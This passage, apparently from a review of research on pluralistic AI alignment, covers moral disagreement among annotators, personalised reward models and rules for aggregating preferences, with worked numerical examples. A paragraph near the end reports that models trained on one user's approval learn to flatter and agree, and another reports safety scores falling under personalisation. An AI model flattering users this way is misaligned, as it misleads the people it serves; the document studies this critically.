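*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) uses labels that are closer to moral judgments than ratings of toxicity or politeness are. Its 23 annotators labelled 35,108 tweets for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, marking whether each tweet expressed the virtue, the opposing vice or neither. A standard model scored 62.6 out of 100 at predicting individual labels, and one with a separate layer for each annotator scored 72.8. A simpler version, which learned only how readily each annotator used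 each label, scored 66.8, so about two-fifths of the improvement could come from labelling habits. The data show that people perceive moral content differently, but not that they hold different moral preferences, because someone can recognise an appeal to purity in a tweet without agreeing with it.

### What PRISM adds

PRISM, the dataset that Raj used to test shrinkage, covers many more countries. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. They steered some conversations towards personal values and controversial subjects. The American and British samples roughly match the census, but the full sample is disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

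Before the conversations, participants rated how important it was that an AI system reflect their values. The average was 54 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 26, so the near-neutral average hides many people who care a great deal and many who hardly care. Kirk and colleagues also sorted the opening messages into 22 topics. People with certain traits were more likely to raise certain topics, but each topic came up among people from a wide mix of backgrounds.

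PRISM is less useful for separating disagreement within groups from disagreement between them. Participants wrote their own messages, so two people rarely rated the same reply, and two groups' ratings may differ because the groups asked different things.

The survey also asked participants to describe in their own words how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded all 1,500 answers. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But participants meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims backed by experts, some wanted all sides of an argument, and some wanted unpopular views that experts might reject.

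Traits predicted some of these requests. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely to ask for warmth and helpfulness, and people with graduate degrees were 10.7 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. These gaps are large enough to matter to a developer, but they predict poorly what any one person will ask for. If half the respondents are men, a gap of 12.5 points accounts for only about 2% of the variation in who asked for warmth.

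Most of the answers concern a chatbot's manner or usefulness, but those about safety restrictions are partly moral. Of the 162 people who mentioned them, 65% wanted restrictions, 23% objected and the rest had mixed feelings. Some wanted protection from harm, while others considered the restrictions censorship. The figures are approximate because two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately, and participants wrote down whatever came to mind first.

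### Who rates, and what happens to their disagreements

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether differences between groups of raters carry over to the models trained on their ratings. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then trained seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups and scored the results with GPT-4o-mini.

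Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher in models trained on liberals' ratings than in those trained on conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White raters than with Black raters. These effects were consistent across the seven models, so the choice of raters does affect how a model behaves.

A second experiment varied how the researchers handled disagreement between raters of the same reply.

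| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity from the untrained model |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating at random | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

The gap between using all ratings and using the majority vote is 0.084, more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Using all ratings also gives the model more data, but averaging worked nearly as well even though it leaves only one label per reply, as a majority vote does. If one rater finds a reply very toxic, that rating affects the average but may not change the majority vote. However, less toxicity does not necessarily mean better representation, because a rater who thinks that models are already too cautious would consider the largest reduction the worst result.

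The raters also disagreed considerably within each group. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on toxicity was 0.38 among women and among men, and ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across ethnic and political groups. A model trained on "women's ratings" therefore still combines ratings from women who would have given opposite labels.

Majority labels can make a judgment look more settled than it is, as in *HateXplain*, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained a classifier on the majority labels. It was right about 80% of the time on undisputed posts and 58% on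 disputed ones.

Some of that drop is unavoidable, because "right" means matching a majority that was often two people against one. It is harder to defend the classifier's confidence, which averaged 71% for its wrong answers on posts where people disagreed about hateful versus offensive. A version with a separate output for each annotator averaged 50% confidence in its errors, but its accuracy on disputed posts fell to 55%. That version also discarded the disagreement, though at the last step instead of the first, by averaging all the annotators' outputs before answering.

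Most of the disagreement does not seem to come from carelessness. Annotators marked the words that led to their labels, and 73% of the pairs who chose different labels marked substantially overlapping words. These annotators seem to have noticed the same thing but set different thresholds for hate. Because the dataset has no information about the annotators' backgrounds, Muhumuza and colleagues could not test whether the thresholds differ between social groups or only between individuals.

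Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, studied a single country by asking 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot replies to prompts on religious, cultural and other value-laden matters. Each of 107 prompts had three replies, and three people marked each reply as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, more than one reply was accepted by at least two of the three people, so a system that keeps only the most popular reply discards others that also have majority support.

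This is a good reason not to treat the winning reply as the only acceptable one, but weak evidence of distinct moral outlooks within Malaysia. Participants accepted 65% of all replies. If each person had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The 79% may therefore reflect only how readily people accepted replies. It also doesn't show whether Malaysia's ethnic groups disagree, because the researchers assigned prompts to participants without regard to ethnicity.

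### When a group model is worth having

Group models are practical because they need far less data than individual models. In country A above, about 100 people answering two plain dilemmas each would be enough to estimate the mean weight with a standard error of 0.2. Estimating one person's weight as precisely would take about 125 answers from that person. A developer who cannot collect that many answers from each person can at least avoid applying country A's average to country B.

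Comparing groups can also reveal that a system reflects some groups' views less well than others. Occhipinti and colleagues compared 23 open-weight language models with 971 American annotators who had rated politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. When not told whose view to take, most models matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones. A single accuracy figure for all annotators would have hidden this difference. Group comparisons matter most when the question concerns the group itself. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend that members of communities attacked in hateful posts help label those posts, because their judgment may differ systematically from that of a pool in which they are outnumbered. They add that this work exposes those members to more abuse, so it should be voluntary and properly paid.

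Social groups can also act collectively. A religious community, for example, can object to how a system treats its members, choose representatives and negotiate a change. People whom an algorithm has grouped by preference usually cannot do this, because they do not know that the group exists.

A survey that Chua and colleagues cite shows both the value and the limits of group averages. In 2024 the Merdeka Center, a Malaysian polling organisation, asked young people about special privileges for Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and indigenous peoples. Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malays, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians preferred equal treatment. A national average would suggest no clear view and hide this difference between the groups. Group averages would show the difference,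 but they would still misrepresent up to 27% of the young Malays and 35% of the young East Malaysians. They would also predict opposite answers for someone who is both Malay and East Malaysian, depending on which group's average was used.

Narrower groups would hide fewer individual differences, but each would have fewer annotators. The traits that Occhipinti and colleagues used (two genders, eight age bands, three races and three levels of education) make 144 combinations, with about seven annotators for each. With groups this small, a group model needs nearly as many answers per person as an individual one.

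Instead of collecting data from a group, developers sometimes describe the group to a language model and ask it to answer as a member would. In the same study, this tended to move the models' predictions towards the real ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, and combining two traits made it worse. When Llama 70B rated the Reddit comment as a woman, it assigned 84% probability to "not offensive at all", which only two of the four women had chosen. The largest models in the study had 70 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better. But a model that imitates a typical member will still not represent the woman who found the comment very offensive.

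A group average does less harm when it is a starting estimate that a person's own answers can override, as in a hierarchical model. How much it helps depends on the question. In *Beyond Demographics*, demographic traits barely helped predict how new American annotators would rate offensiveness, politeness and the other qualities tested. Nationality may be a better guide on sexual and family matters, where country averages differ more, but even then the averages do not show how many people in each country disagree with them.

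## Can a system learn one person's moral preferences from a few answers?

Estimating a single weight precisely can take about 125 questions, more than most people will answer. The 2018 hierarchical model supplements a person's few answers with the group's average weights. Newer designs mainly use other people's answers to learn which features matter, so a new person's answers are needed only to estimate how much weight that person gives each feature.

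### Shared features, personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe the main current design. It is a personalised reward model, meaning that its scores depend on whose preferences it is meant to represent:

score for person h = w_h1 × φ₁(prompt, reply) + … + w_hd × φ_d(prompt, reply)

The φs are reward features, numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and the reply. The features are the same for everyone, and only the weights w_h differ from person to person. Noothigattu and colleagues had to write their list of features by hand, whereas here the model learns unnamed features during training.

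Suppose training had found two features of replies about euthanasia: how far a reply supports the patient's choice and how far it stresses protecting life. Reply A scores 0.9 and 0.1 on them, and reply B scores 0.2 and 0.8. For someone with weights of 2 and 1, A scores higher overall by 2 × 0.7 − 1 × 0.7 = 0.7, so she chooses it 67% of the time. For someone with weights of 1 and 3, A scores lower by 1.4, so he chooses it 20% of the time.

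Fitting has two stages. The first uses comparisons from many raters, each labeled with a code that shows which answers came from the same rater. The program adjusts the language model and every rater's weights together to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. In the second stage, a new person answers some comparisons, and the program fits only that person's weights while the features stay fixed. This second fit is ordinary logistic regression, which, unlike the EM algorithm, cannot get stuck in a poor solution.

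Learning individual preferences could help a lot when people disagree. In the invented 80/20 population, a system that always spares the child matches 73% of all choices but only 12% of the minority's. A system that adapts to each person's group could match 88% of the choices in both groups.

Barreto and colleagues tested the design on simulated raters so that they could control how much the raters disagreed. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a reply, such as its length or its number of adverbs, giving 2¹³ = 8,192 possible raters. The system was not given the list of properties. With 32 learned features and ten answers from each of 500 new raters, it correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. Refitting only the last layer of an ordinary reward model did no better than leaving the model unchanged, which suggests that features learned without distinguishing between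 raters don't capture how their preferences differ. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o performed at chance when given the same ten answers in their prompts, though both models are now old.

The test did not involve moral views, and its raters were perfectly consistent. The design also depends on who the raters are. If none of them cares whether a car stays on course or swerves, the system gets no training signal to learn a feature for it. A new person who cares only about that will then look erratic, however many questions she answers.

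### Why more answers from the same raters are not enough

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the whole population. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most:

(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

Here m is the number of raters and n is the number of answers from each. W measures how much the error varies from answer to answer for the same person, and B measures how much the average error varies between people. More answers per rater reduce W/n but do not change B. Suppose the error runs from 0 to 1, W is 0.08, B is 0.02 and δ is 5%.

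| Raters | Answers each | Total answers | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.016 |

Collecting a hundred times as many answers from the same 100 people barely helps, because those people may be unlike everyone else. For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is lowest when each rater answers only one question. But the bound covers only how well the training data represent the population for a given model. It doesn't account for whether the data contain enough information to fit each rater's weights, and one answer provides very little information about 32 weights. Finding types of people also requires several answers from each person, so it is more practical to recruit many raters and ask each of them a moderate number of questions.

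### Other ways to adapt to a newcomer

Variational preference learning (VPL), proposed in 2024, estimates a person's preferences without a second fitting stage. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how one network condenses a person's past comparisons into a hidden variable, which another network uses to score new replies. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) points out that the first network needs a fixed number of answers from everyone, and that training can end in "posterior collapse", where the hidden variable stops making a difference and everyone gets much the same scores. On existing raters, Barreto and colleagues' own design was 61.6% accurate, almost the same as VPL's published 61.5%.

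*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) also gives each person a weighted mix of shared scoring functions, and it uses meta-learning to train the starting weights. During training, the program adjusts these weights using a few of one user's answers and tests the result on that user's other answers. It then changes the starting weights and the shared functions so that the next adjustment will work better. Users whom the model still predicts badly count for more in this step, which is meant to stop the majority from dominating.

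Their tests used real people's judgments, and the gains were small. On PRISM, a single Bradley–Terry model for everyone was right 64.4% of the time and the meta-learned model 64.9%, or 65.3% with a newer underlying model. LoRe, which has the same architecture as Barreto and colleagues' design, was right 63.0% of the time, less often than the single model. It did slightly better than the single model on summaries of Reddit posts, where each person had supplied more answers. So on PRISM, the real data closest to moral questions, fitting personal weights was not reliably more accurate than using one model for everyone.

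For the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, even the meta-learned model was right only about 38% of the time. This low score could be due to chance, because users had only about three conversations each for testing. If each user had ten test comparisons, a model that was right 65% of the time for everybody would still score about 37% on its apparent worst tenth. The extra emphasis on hard-to-predict users raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth by less than a percentage point.

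Kalra and colleagues try to learn the shared part without knowing who gave which answer. For each comparison, they subtract the numerical description of the rejected option from that of the chosen one. They then use principal component analysis to find the few directions in which these differences vary most. The system keeps each direction and its opposite, since one person may want what another avoids. A new person's answers determine how much weight each direction gets.

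This is consistent with the proofs about what anonymous answers can reveal, because the directions describe ways in which choices vary, not how many people hold each view, and the newcomer's own answers are linked. But in the simulations, the method did worse with anonymous data. In a driving task, it predicted 78.7% of new users' choices from anonymous data and 84.9% with rater codes, while a single reward model predicted 70.2%. In the hardest kitchen task, a robot trained with the anonymous version did what its user wanted about 5% of the time, compared with 66% for the version with codes. Each simulated user wanted just one thing, such as an open microwave door, so these preferences were much simpler than a moral outlook.

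### Inferences in words, and how people correct them

None of these designs can tell a person what it has concluded about them. If someone keeps a friend's secret in one dilemma, the reason could be privacy, loyalty or dislike of a scene, and the fitted weights will divide the credit in some way that nobody can read. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, address both problems by naming the features and showing them to the person. Their method builds the features in five steps:

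1. It samples pairs of options from a collection of dilemmas, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model lists reasons for choosing each option.
3. The language model groups the reasons into ten dimensions and describes both ends of each. One runs from "Public" to "Private", and others concern moral integrity, social harmony and tradition.
4. The language model compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turns its verdicts into scores.
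5. A regression finds the direction in the 4,096 numbers describing each option that best predicts those scores.

After each answer, the system can now pick the three dimensions on which the two options differ most and state in words what the choice would imply about them, for instance that the person likes privacy. In one version of the experiment, the person keeps or removes each statement. In the other, they move it to any of five levels, from "skip" through "indifferent" to "love".

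These corrections become numbers. Suppose privacy comes up after four choices, with implied values of +2, +2, +1 and −1, and the person rejects the last one. If she can only remove it, it counts as zero and the average rises from 1.0 to 1.25. If she can change it to +1, the average becomes 1.5. The program rescales these averages and then chooses the weights θ that minimise:

−(log-likelihood of the choices) + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

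The first term rewards weights that predict the person's choices, the second discourages very large weights, and the third pulls the weights towards θ̄, the values from her corrections. The third term works like shrinkage in a hierarchical model, except that it pulls the weights towards the person's own account of herself instead of the group mean. Someone who disagrees with the majority and has answered only a few questions is therefore not pulled towards the majority's view.

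The researchers tested this on 450 people recruited online, who each chose the "more ethical or understandable" action in 20 everyday dilemmas. They randomly assigned people to make choices only, to keep or remove statements, or to change levels. They then built two models from each person's data, and the table shows how much better the first did than the second. A typical session took about 14 minutes.

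| Group | Models compared | Accuracy on other choices | Preference for its profile | Rating of its prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only (153 people) | Ten named dimensions against ten random ones | +8.1 points | – | +1.46 |
| Keep or remove (146) | With corrections against without | +4.5 points | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Change level (151) | With corrections against without | +2.3 points | +0.64 | +0.81 |

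For the profile column, participants used a six-point scale to compare two written summaries of their preferences. Positive numbers favour the first model. For the last column, they rated one prediction from each model. All the differences are statistically significant.

The named dimensions brought the biggest improvement, even before any corrections. They also predicted moral choices better than the ten directions in which the options varied most, so the reasons a language model gives for a choice seem close to the ones people act on. Corrections helped most after the first few choices, when a new user needs the help, and helped less as choices accumulated.

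These results have several limitations. The accuracy figures come from models that Wojtowicz and colleagues refitted afterwards, using settings chosen on other participants, because the live version had given the corrections too much influence. But the profiles and predictions that people rated came from the live version. The comparisons leave out a pooled model, so they do not show that 20 choices and some corrections predict a person better than knowing what most people chose. The gains are averages, and people with unusual views may have gained less. Everything took place in one sitting, and people's corrections may be no more stable over time than their choices.

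In a parallel study with 449 people choosing films, keeping or removing statements did not improve accuracy (−0.7 points), yet people preferred the corrected profile by 1.07, more than twice the margin for moral dilemmas. People can therefore endorse a description of themselves that predicts their choices no better. They could be more tempted to do so when it describes them as valuing moral integrity.

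Another limit is that people can correct only the dimensions the language model came up with, and the researchers note that these may carry the model's biases. As on the Moral Machine site, people have no way to say that a factor such as tradition should not count.

### Minority users and the cost to other abilities

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets. One contains five people's judgments of summaries. The other two are synthetic, including a version of PersonalLLM that uses eight existing reward models in place of users. The potential gain from personalisation depends on how much users disagree and how consistent each one is. A majority vote matched each of the five annotators 81% to 87% of the time, which left little to gain, and nearly all the methods performed about equally well on the annotators' data.

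The eighth PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. A single reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, but a separate model trained only on the user's own data succeeded. A third method, which learns shared and personal preferences together, was only partly successful for this user, though it had the best average accuracy and beat separate models by up to 6% overall. A developer who chose a method by its average accuracy would therefore have picked one that worked less well for this user than a separate model.

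But training a separate model for each person takes a lot of data. For newcomers with 30 to 300 comparisons, a meta-learning method called group preference optimisation worked best, and did nearly as well as separate models trained on the full dataset. Using the model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using a single model for everyone. These newcomers were simulated, and their answers were perfectly consistent. When Cai and colleagues tried the same method on PRISM's real participants, it did no better than a single model.

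Dong and colleagues also measured what they call the personalisation tax. They took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well, trained it further on one user's preferences, and retested it on a standard benchmark. Little changed with the summaries, but with the two synthetic datasets the model predicted the user better while its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%. The users had not asked for unsafe replies, but the training rewarded only agreement with one user. The result comes from retraining a whole model for each person, so it may not apply to designs that change only a few weights.

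### The case for personal preferences

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on aggregated feedback serves an "average user" who may not exist. Every method of aggregation favours somebody, and people who disagree with the majority on several matters lose on all of them. On this view, personalisation would serve such people better without making the majority worse off, and would let people define their own values instead of inheriting the annotators'.

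Most of the evidence concerns style and usefulness. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks, and gives examples such as how technical an explanation should be. The claim that nobody loses is plausible for these uses, since giving one user shorter replies doesn't change the replies other users get. It is also plausible for some moral uses, such as a tool that helps a patient work out which treatments fit her own convictions, but it fails when acting on one person's values affects someone else.

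Flattery is a danger even when nobody else is affected. A system that knows someone opposes euthanasia can use that knowledge to predict his choices, or to tell him he is right. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, note that people reward agreement more consistently than correction, so models trained for approval learn to agree. Disagreement among annotators limits this effect when one reward model is trained on many people's feedback, but not when a model is trained on one person's approval. Such a model could also make his views so comfortable that he never reconsiders them.

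Gârbacea accepts these risks but replies that aggregation shapes opinion too, citing a study in which prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. The proposed remedy is to satisfy a user's preferences only while maintaining a minimum diversity of viewpoints. Many people would also rather not be exposed only to views like their own, and a system could learn that preference along with the others. The proposal is sensible but untested, and the film study suggests that users' approval would be a poor test of whether it works.

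Privacy is harder to protect when a system learns moral preferences rather than stylistic ones, because a record of someone's moral choices can reveal their politics, religion or health even if they never mention them. Gârbacea recommends collecting less data, letting people inspect and delete their profiles, and keeping data on users' own devices where possible. Barreto and colleagues' design suits the last recommendation, because a phone could fit the short list of weights without sending the person's answers anywhere. The weights would still be sensitive. A profile in plain words is easier for its owner to correct, but an employer or the police could also read it more easily.

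### Fixed limits, and preferences a system should not learn

For harm to third parties, Gârbacea's answer is "bounded personalization", which sorts behaviour by whom it affects:

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Personalise | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Personalise with safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms others |

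Most moral questions put to a chatbot belong in the middle row, where users should be able to see and override what the system has learned. A driverless car that gave its passengers' interests extra weight because its owner does would belong in the bottom row. Decisions that bind everyone need a common rule, and pedestrians never agreed to the owner's weights.

Kazeev and Phan go further and argue that some preferences should not be a target of training at all, however many people share them. Where bribery is routine, a model that learned local preferences would help people pay bribes. They want competence to be the goal, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness to be constraints on how a system pursues it. A model may write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial, and it refuses when no answer meets the constraints. Within those limits, they leave many value trade-offs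 to the user. In practice this is close to Gârbacea's scheme, although the two proposals have opposite starting points.

Whether a user can override the limits depends on how the designer builds them in. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding features for agreed qualities, such as safety, to the learned ones. But if safety has a personal weight like any other feature, a user's preference for other qualities can outweigh it. Suppose a dangerous reply scores 3 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, and a cautious one scores 1 for both. A user with weights of 2 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety gives the dangerous reply 5.5 and the cautious one 2.5. A fixed limit removes the dangerous reply before the personal weights are applied, so it can't be chosen whatever the user's weights are.

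Setting limits on which preferences a system may learn is harder than enforcing them. Accuracy is the easiest limit to defend, because people can check a factual claim without asking who likes it. Lawfulness is more awkward for moral minorities, because laws often express the majority's morals. Helping a terminally ill person to die, for example, is a crime in some countries and a medical service in others. Kazeev and Phan say they are defending only rules that apply predictably and to everyone, not every statute. That seems to let a system represent a user's view that a law is wrong while refusing to help break it. Gârbacea would settle the limits through open deliberation that people can contest, but the system could then be barred from learning an outvoted minority's convictions.

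## What can replace the average when one decision must serve everyone?

A car can swerve only one way, and a company that offers one chatbot to the public must decide which requests it will refuse from everyone. Personalised reward models can show who would object to such a decision, but someone still has to choose a rule for combining people's views.

Suppose again that 70% of people care only about how many children a car spares, and 30% care only about how many elderly people it spares. In a dilemma between one child and one elderly person, each group scores its own choice 1 and the other 0. The last column of the table adds a third manoeuvre that gives both people a 60% chance of survival, so both groups score it 0.6.

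| Rule | Plain dilemmas in which the elderly person lives | With the third manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Average everyone's weights | None | Always spares the child |
| Take the median of each weight | None | Always spares the child |
| Follow a random person each time | About 30% | Child 70%, elderly person 30% |
| Do the best for the worse-off camp | 50% | Always takes the third manoeuvre |
| Share decisions out in proportion | 30% | Child 70%, elderly person 30%, if each camp accepts only its favourite |

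Averaging gives this minority about a quarter of disputes when dilemmas vary widely, but none when every dispute has the same form.

### The middle value of each weight

A coordinate-wise median sets each feature's weight to the middle value in the population. More than half of the people here give each child a weight of 1 and each elderly person a weight of 0, so the medians are 1 and 0. The car then follows the majority in every dilemma. Feffer and Heidari suggest that this may be worse than averaging, because the majority wins every dispute even when everybody reports truthfully.

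Unlike the average, the median can't be shifted by one person exaggerating. Ana, Ben and Chloe had weights of +2, +1 and −4 on sparing a child, with a median of +1. If Chloe claimed −400, the median would stay at +1, but the average would fall to about −132. The median protects against people acting alone, but a group that coordinates its reports can sometimes still gain. The geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's weights, does not in general prevent even one person from gaining by misreporting.

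Medians can also produce a combination of weights that nobody holds. Suppose a population has three equal camps, one that cares only about children, one only about elderly people and one only about pedestrians. Two-thirds of the population give each feature a weight of zero, so all three medians are zero. The system would score the options equally in every dilemma, although everybody has a firm view.

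### One person chosen at random

Under random dictatorship, the system picks one person at random and follows their preferences. A minority of 30% then decides 30% of disputes on average, whatever the angle between the two camps' preferences. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if the system picks them, and in that case a truthful report serves them best.

The result depends on how often the system draws. If a manufacturer draws one person and installs that person's weights in every car, there is a 30% chance that the minority wins every dispute and a 70% chance that it wins none. Drawing a new person for each accident gives both camps close to their share of wins over many accidents, but two identical accidents can end differently purely by chance.

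Feffer and Heidari report that economists have known about this rule for decades and mostly dislike it. Allan Gibbard, who studied it in the 1970s, called such rules "unattractive" because they leave "too much to chance" and ignore everyone except the person picked. Richard Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should settle momentous social decisions, which may well include the ethics of driverless cars.

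The rule also misses compromises. Nobody ranks the third manoeuvre first, so a randomly chosen person never picks it. Yet its average score is 0.6, higher than the 0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) that random selection achieves. If one person in a thousand wanted the car to kill as many people as possible, the car would do so in one accident in a thousand. A designer can rule out such options beforehand, but someone then has to decide which views are unacceptable.

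A rule can use chance without sharing out influence in this way. Maximal lotteries, which the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues describes, follow the same principle as Nash learning from human feedback. A maximal lottery randomises when majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If a steady 70% majority prefers one option, the lottery picks that option every time.

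### Training for the worst-off group

Max-min training comes from the egalitarian principle that society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Chakraborty and colleagues apply it to chatbots by choosing the model that maximises:

(lowest average score that any group gives the model's replies) − β × (distance from the original model)

The number β sets the strength of the usual penalty for straying from earlier behaviour. The training alternates between finding the worst-off group and helping it:

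1. Sort people into groups and fit a reward model to each, using expectation-maximisation.
2. Generate replies with the current chatbot and calculate the average score from each group's reward model.
3. Find the group with the lowest average.
4. Use reinforcement learning to move the chatbot towards replies that this group's reward model scores highly.
5. Return to step 2.

If a car started out always sparing the child, the minority's average would be 0 and the majority's would be 1. Updates would favour the elderly person until the two averages crossed, then shift back towards the child, so the car would end up close to an even split. This would happen whatever the size of the groups. Even a minority of 1% would get its way in about half of the plain dilemmas, which is hard to defend if its members have no more at stake than anyone else.

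In the experiment with film reviews, a pooled model had ignored the 20% of simulated users who wanted short reviews. Max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. The larger experiment used groups whose preferences conflicted more. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by each group's standard, preferred the trained chatbot to the original.

| Disagreement about | Group | Max-min | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, 10:1 |
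|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | First | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| | Second | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Amount of detail | First | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| | Second | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Friendliness | First | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| | Second | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

On friendliness, the second group's rate was 55.6% under max-min and 45.0% under a pooled model trained on ten times as many users from the first group as from the second. This comparison favors max-min, because its reward models were apparently trained on equal numbers of users from each group. When the pooled models were also trained on equal groups, the second group's rate was only 2 to 8 percentage points higher under max-min. Each figure is based on only 50 prompts, so gaps of that size could easily be chance, although max-min was ahead in all six rows.

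### When the worst-off group has given few answers

Max-min training needs a good reward model for each group, but a small minority supplies little data to train one. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that max-min training served the minority worse as its share of the data fell. The minority had to make up about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

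Their remedy adapts the design of personalised reward models. It learns shared features from everybody's answers, and a separate set of weights for each group instead of each person. They prove an error bound that shrinks with the total number of answers, whereas the bound for separate models shrinks only with the number of answers from the group itself. If a group gave 100 of 10,000 answers, this would reduce the bound by a factor of about ten. The real gain must be smaller, because a group's weights still have to be learned from its own answers, yet the bound, taken literally, would hold even for a group that had given none.

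They tested the method on film reviews, school maths problems and single-turn dialogue. For the reviews, the simulated majority wanted short reviews, while the minority wanted reviews that were mainly positive but also short. For the maths problems, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority put 80% of its weight on brevity and the minority put 80% on step-by-step explanation. The table shows the minority's average score on these two tasks when each group had a separate reward model and when the groups shared features.

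| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Maths, separate | Maths, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training with perfect knowledge of both groups' preferences scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. Sharing features helped at every minority size on the reviews, where both groups wanted brevity. On the maths problems it helped the smallest minorities, but separate models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data. Much like shrinkage, sharing fills gaps with information mostly from the majority, which does harm when the minority has enough data of its own and really is different. The method also assumes that the system knows which group each annotator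 belongs to.

### Can comparisons show who is worst off?

Max-min training has a more basic problem, because it compares scores between groups. People's comparisons of outcomes show only the gaps between scores within their own group, so they can't show whether all of the minority's scores should be 10 points higher. Adding those 10 points would make the majority look worse off whatever the car did, so the max-min rule would always spare the child. It would always spare the elderly person if the majority's scores were raised by 10 instead.

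Shirali and colleagues turned this into a theorem about rules that combine the groups' scores for an option into a single number. If adding a constant to any group's scores never changes how the rule ranks options, then under mild conditions, such as continuity, the rule must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the groups' scores plus a constant. Because the added constants can't matter, the change in the combined number between two options can depend only on the gap between each group's scores for them. The effects of successive gaps must also add up, and the only well-behaved functions with that property are linear. The theorem rules out both max-min and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's scores together.

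An affine rule may weight groups unequally, so a designer could count each minority member twice, though Shirali and colleagues say that unequal weights would need strong justification. Unequal weights also don't divide wins in plain dilemmas between the groups. The majority wins all of these dilemmas until each minority member counts for more than 7/3 times as much as a majority member, after which the minority wins them all.

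A defender of max-min can reply that the theorem covers only rules that judge an option solely by its own scores. Shirali and colleagues point out that the Borda count ranks options consistently but falls outside the theorem because it also uses the scores of the alternatives. Max-min can do the same by measuring each group's result against a reference point, since any constant added to that group's scores then cancels.

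But the choice of reference point can decide the outcome. Suppose the original car always spares the child. If the rule measures how far each group falls short of its favourite outcome, it still splits plain dilemmas evenly. If it measures each group's gain over the original car, any change counts as a loss for the majority, and the rule leaves the car unchanged. Comparisons can't show which reference point is fairer.

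Another option is to collect better data. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can reveal the distribution of preferences under suitable conditions, which would let a designer optimise any measure of welfare, including egalitarian ones. Their example compares a reply worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both replies average 2, but the first has higher Nash welfare, which multiplies the values, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

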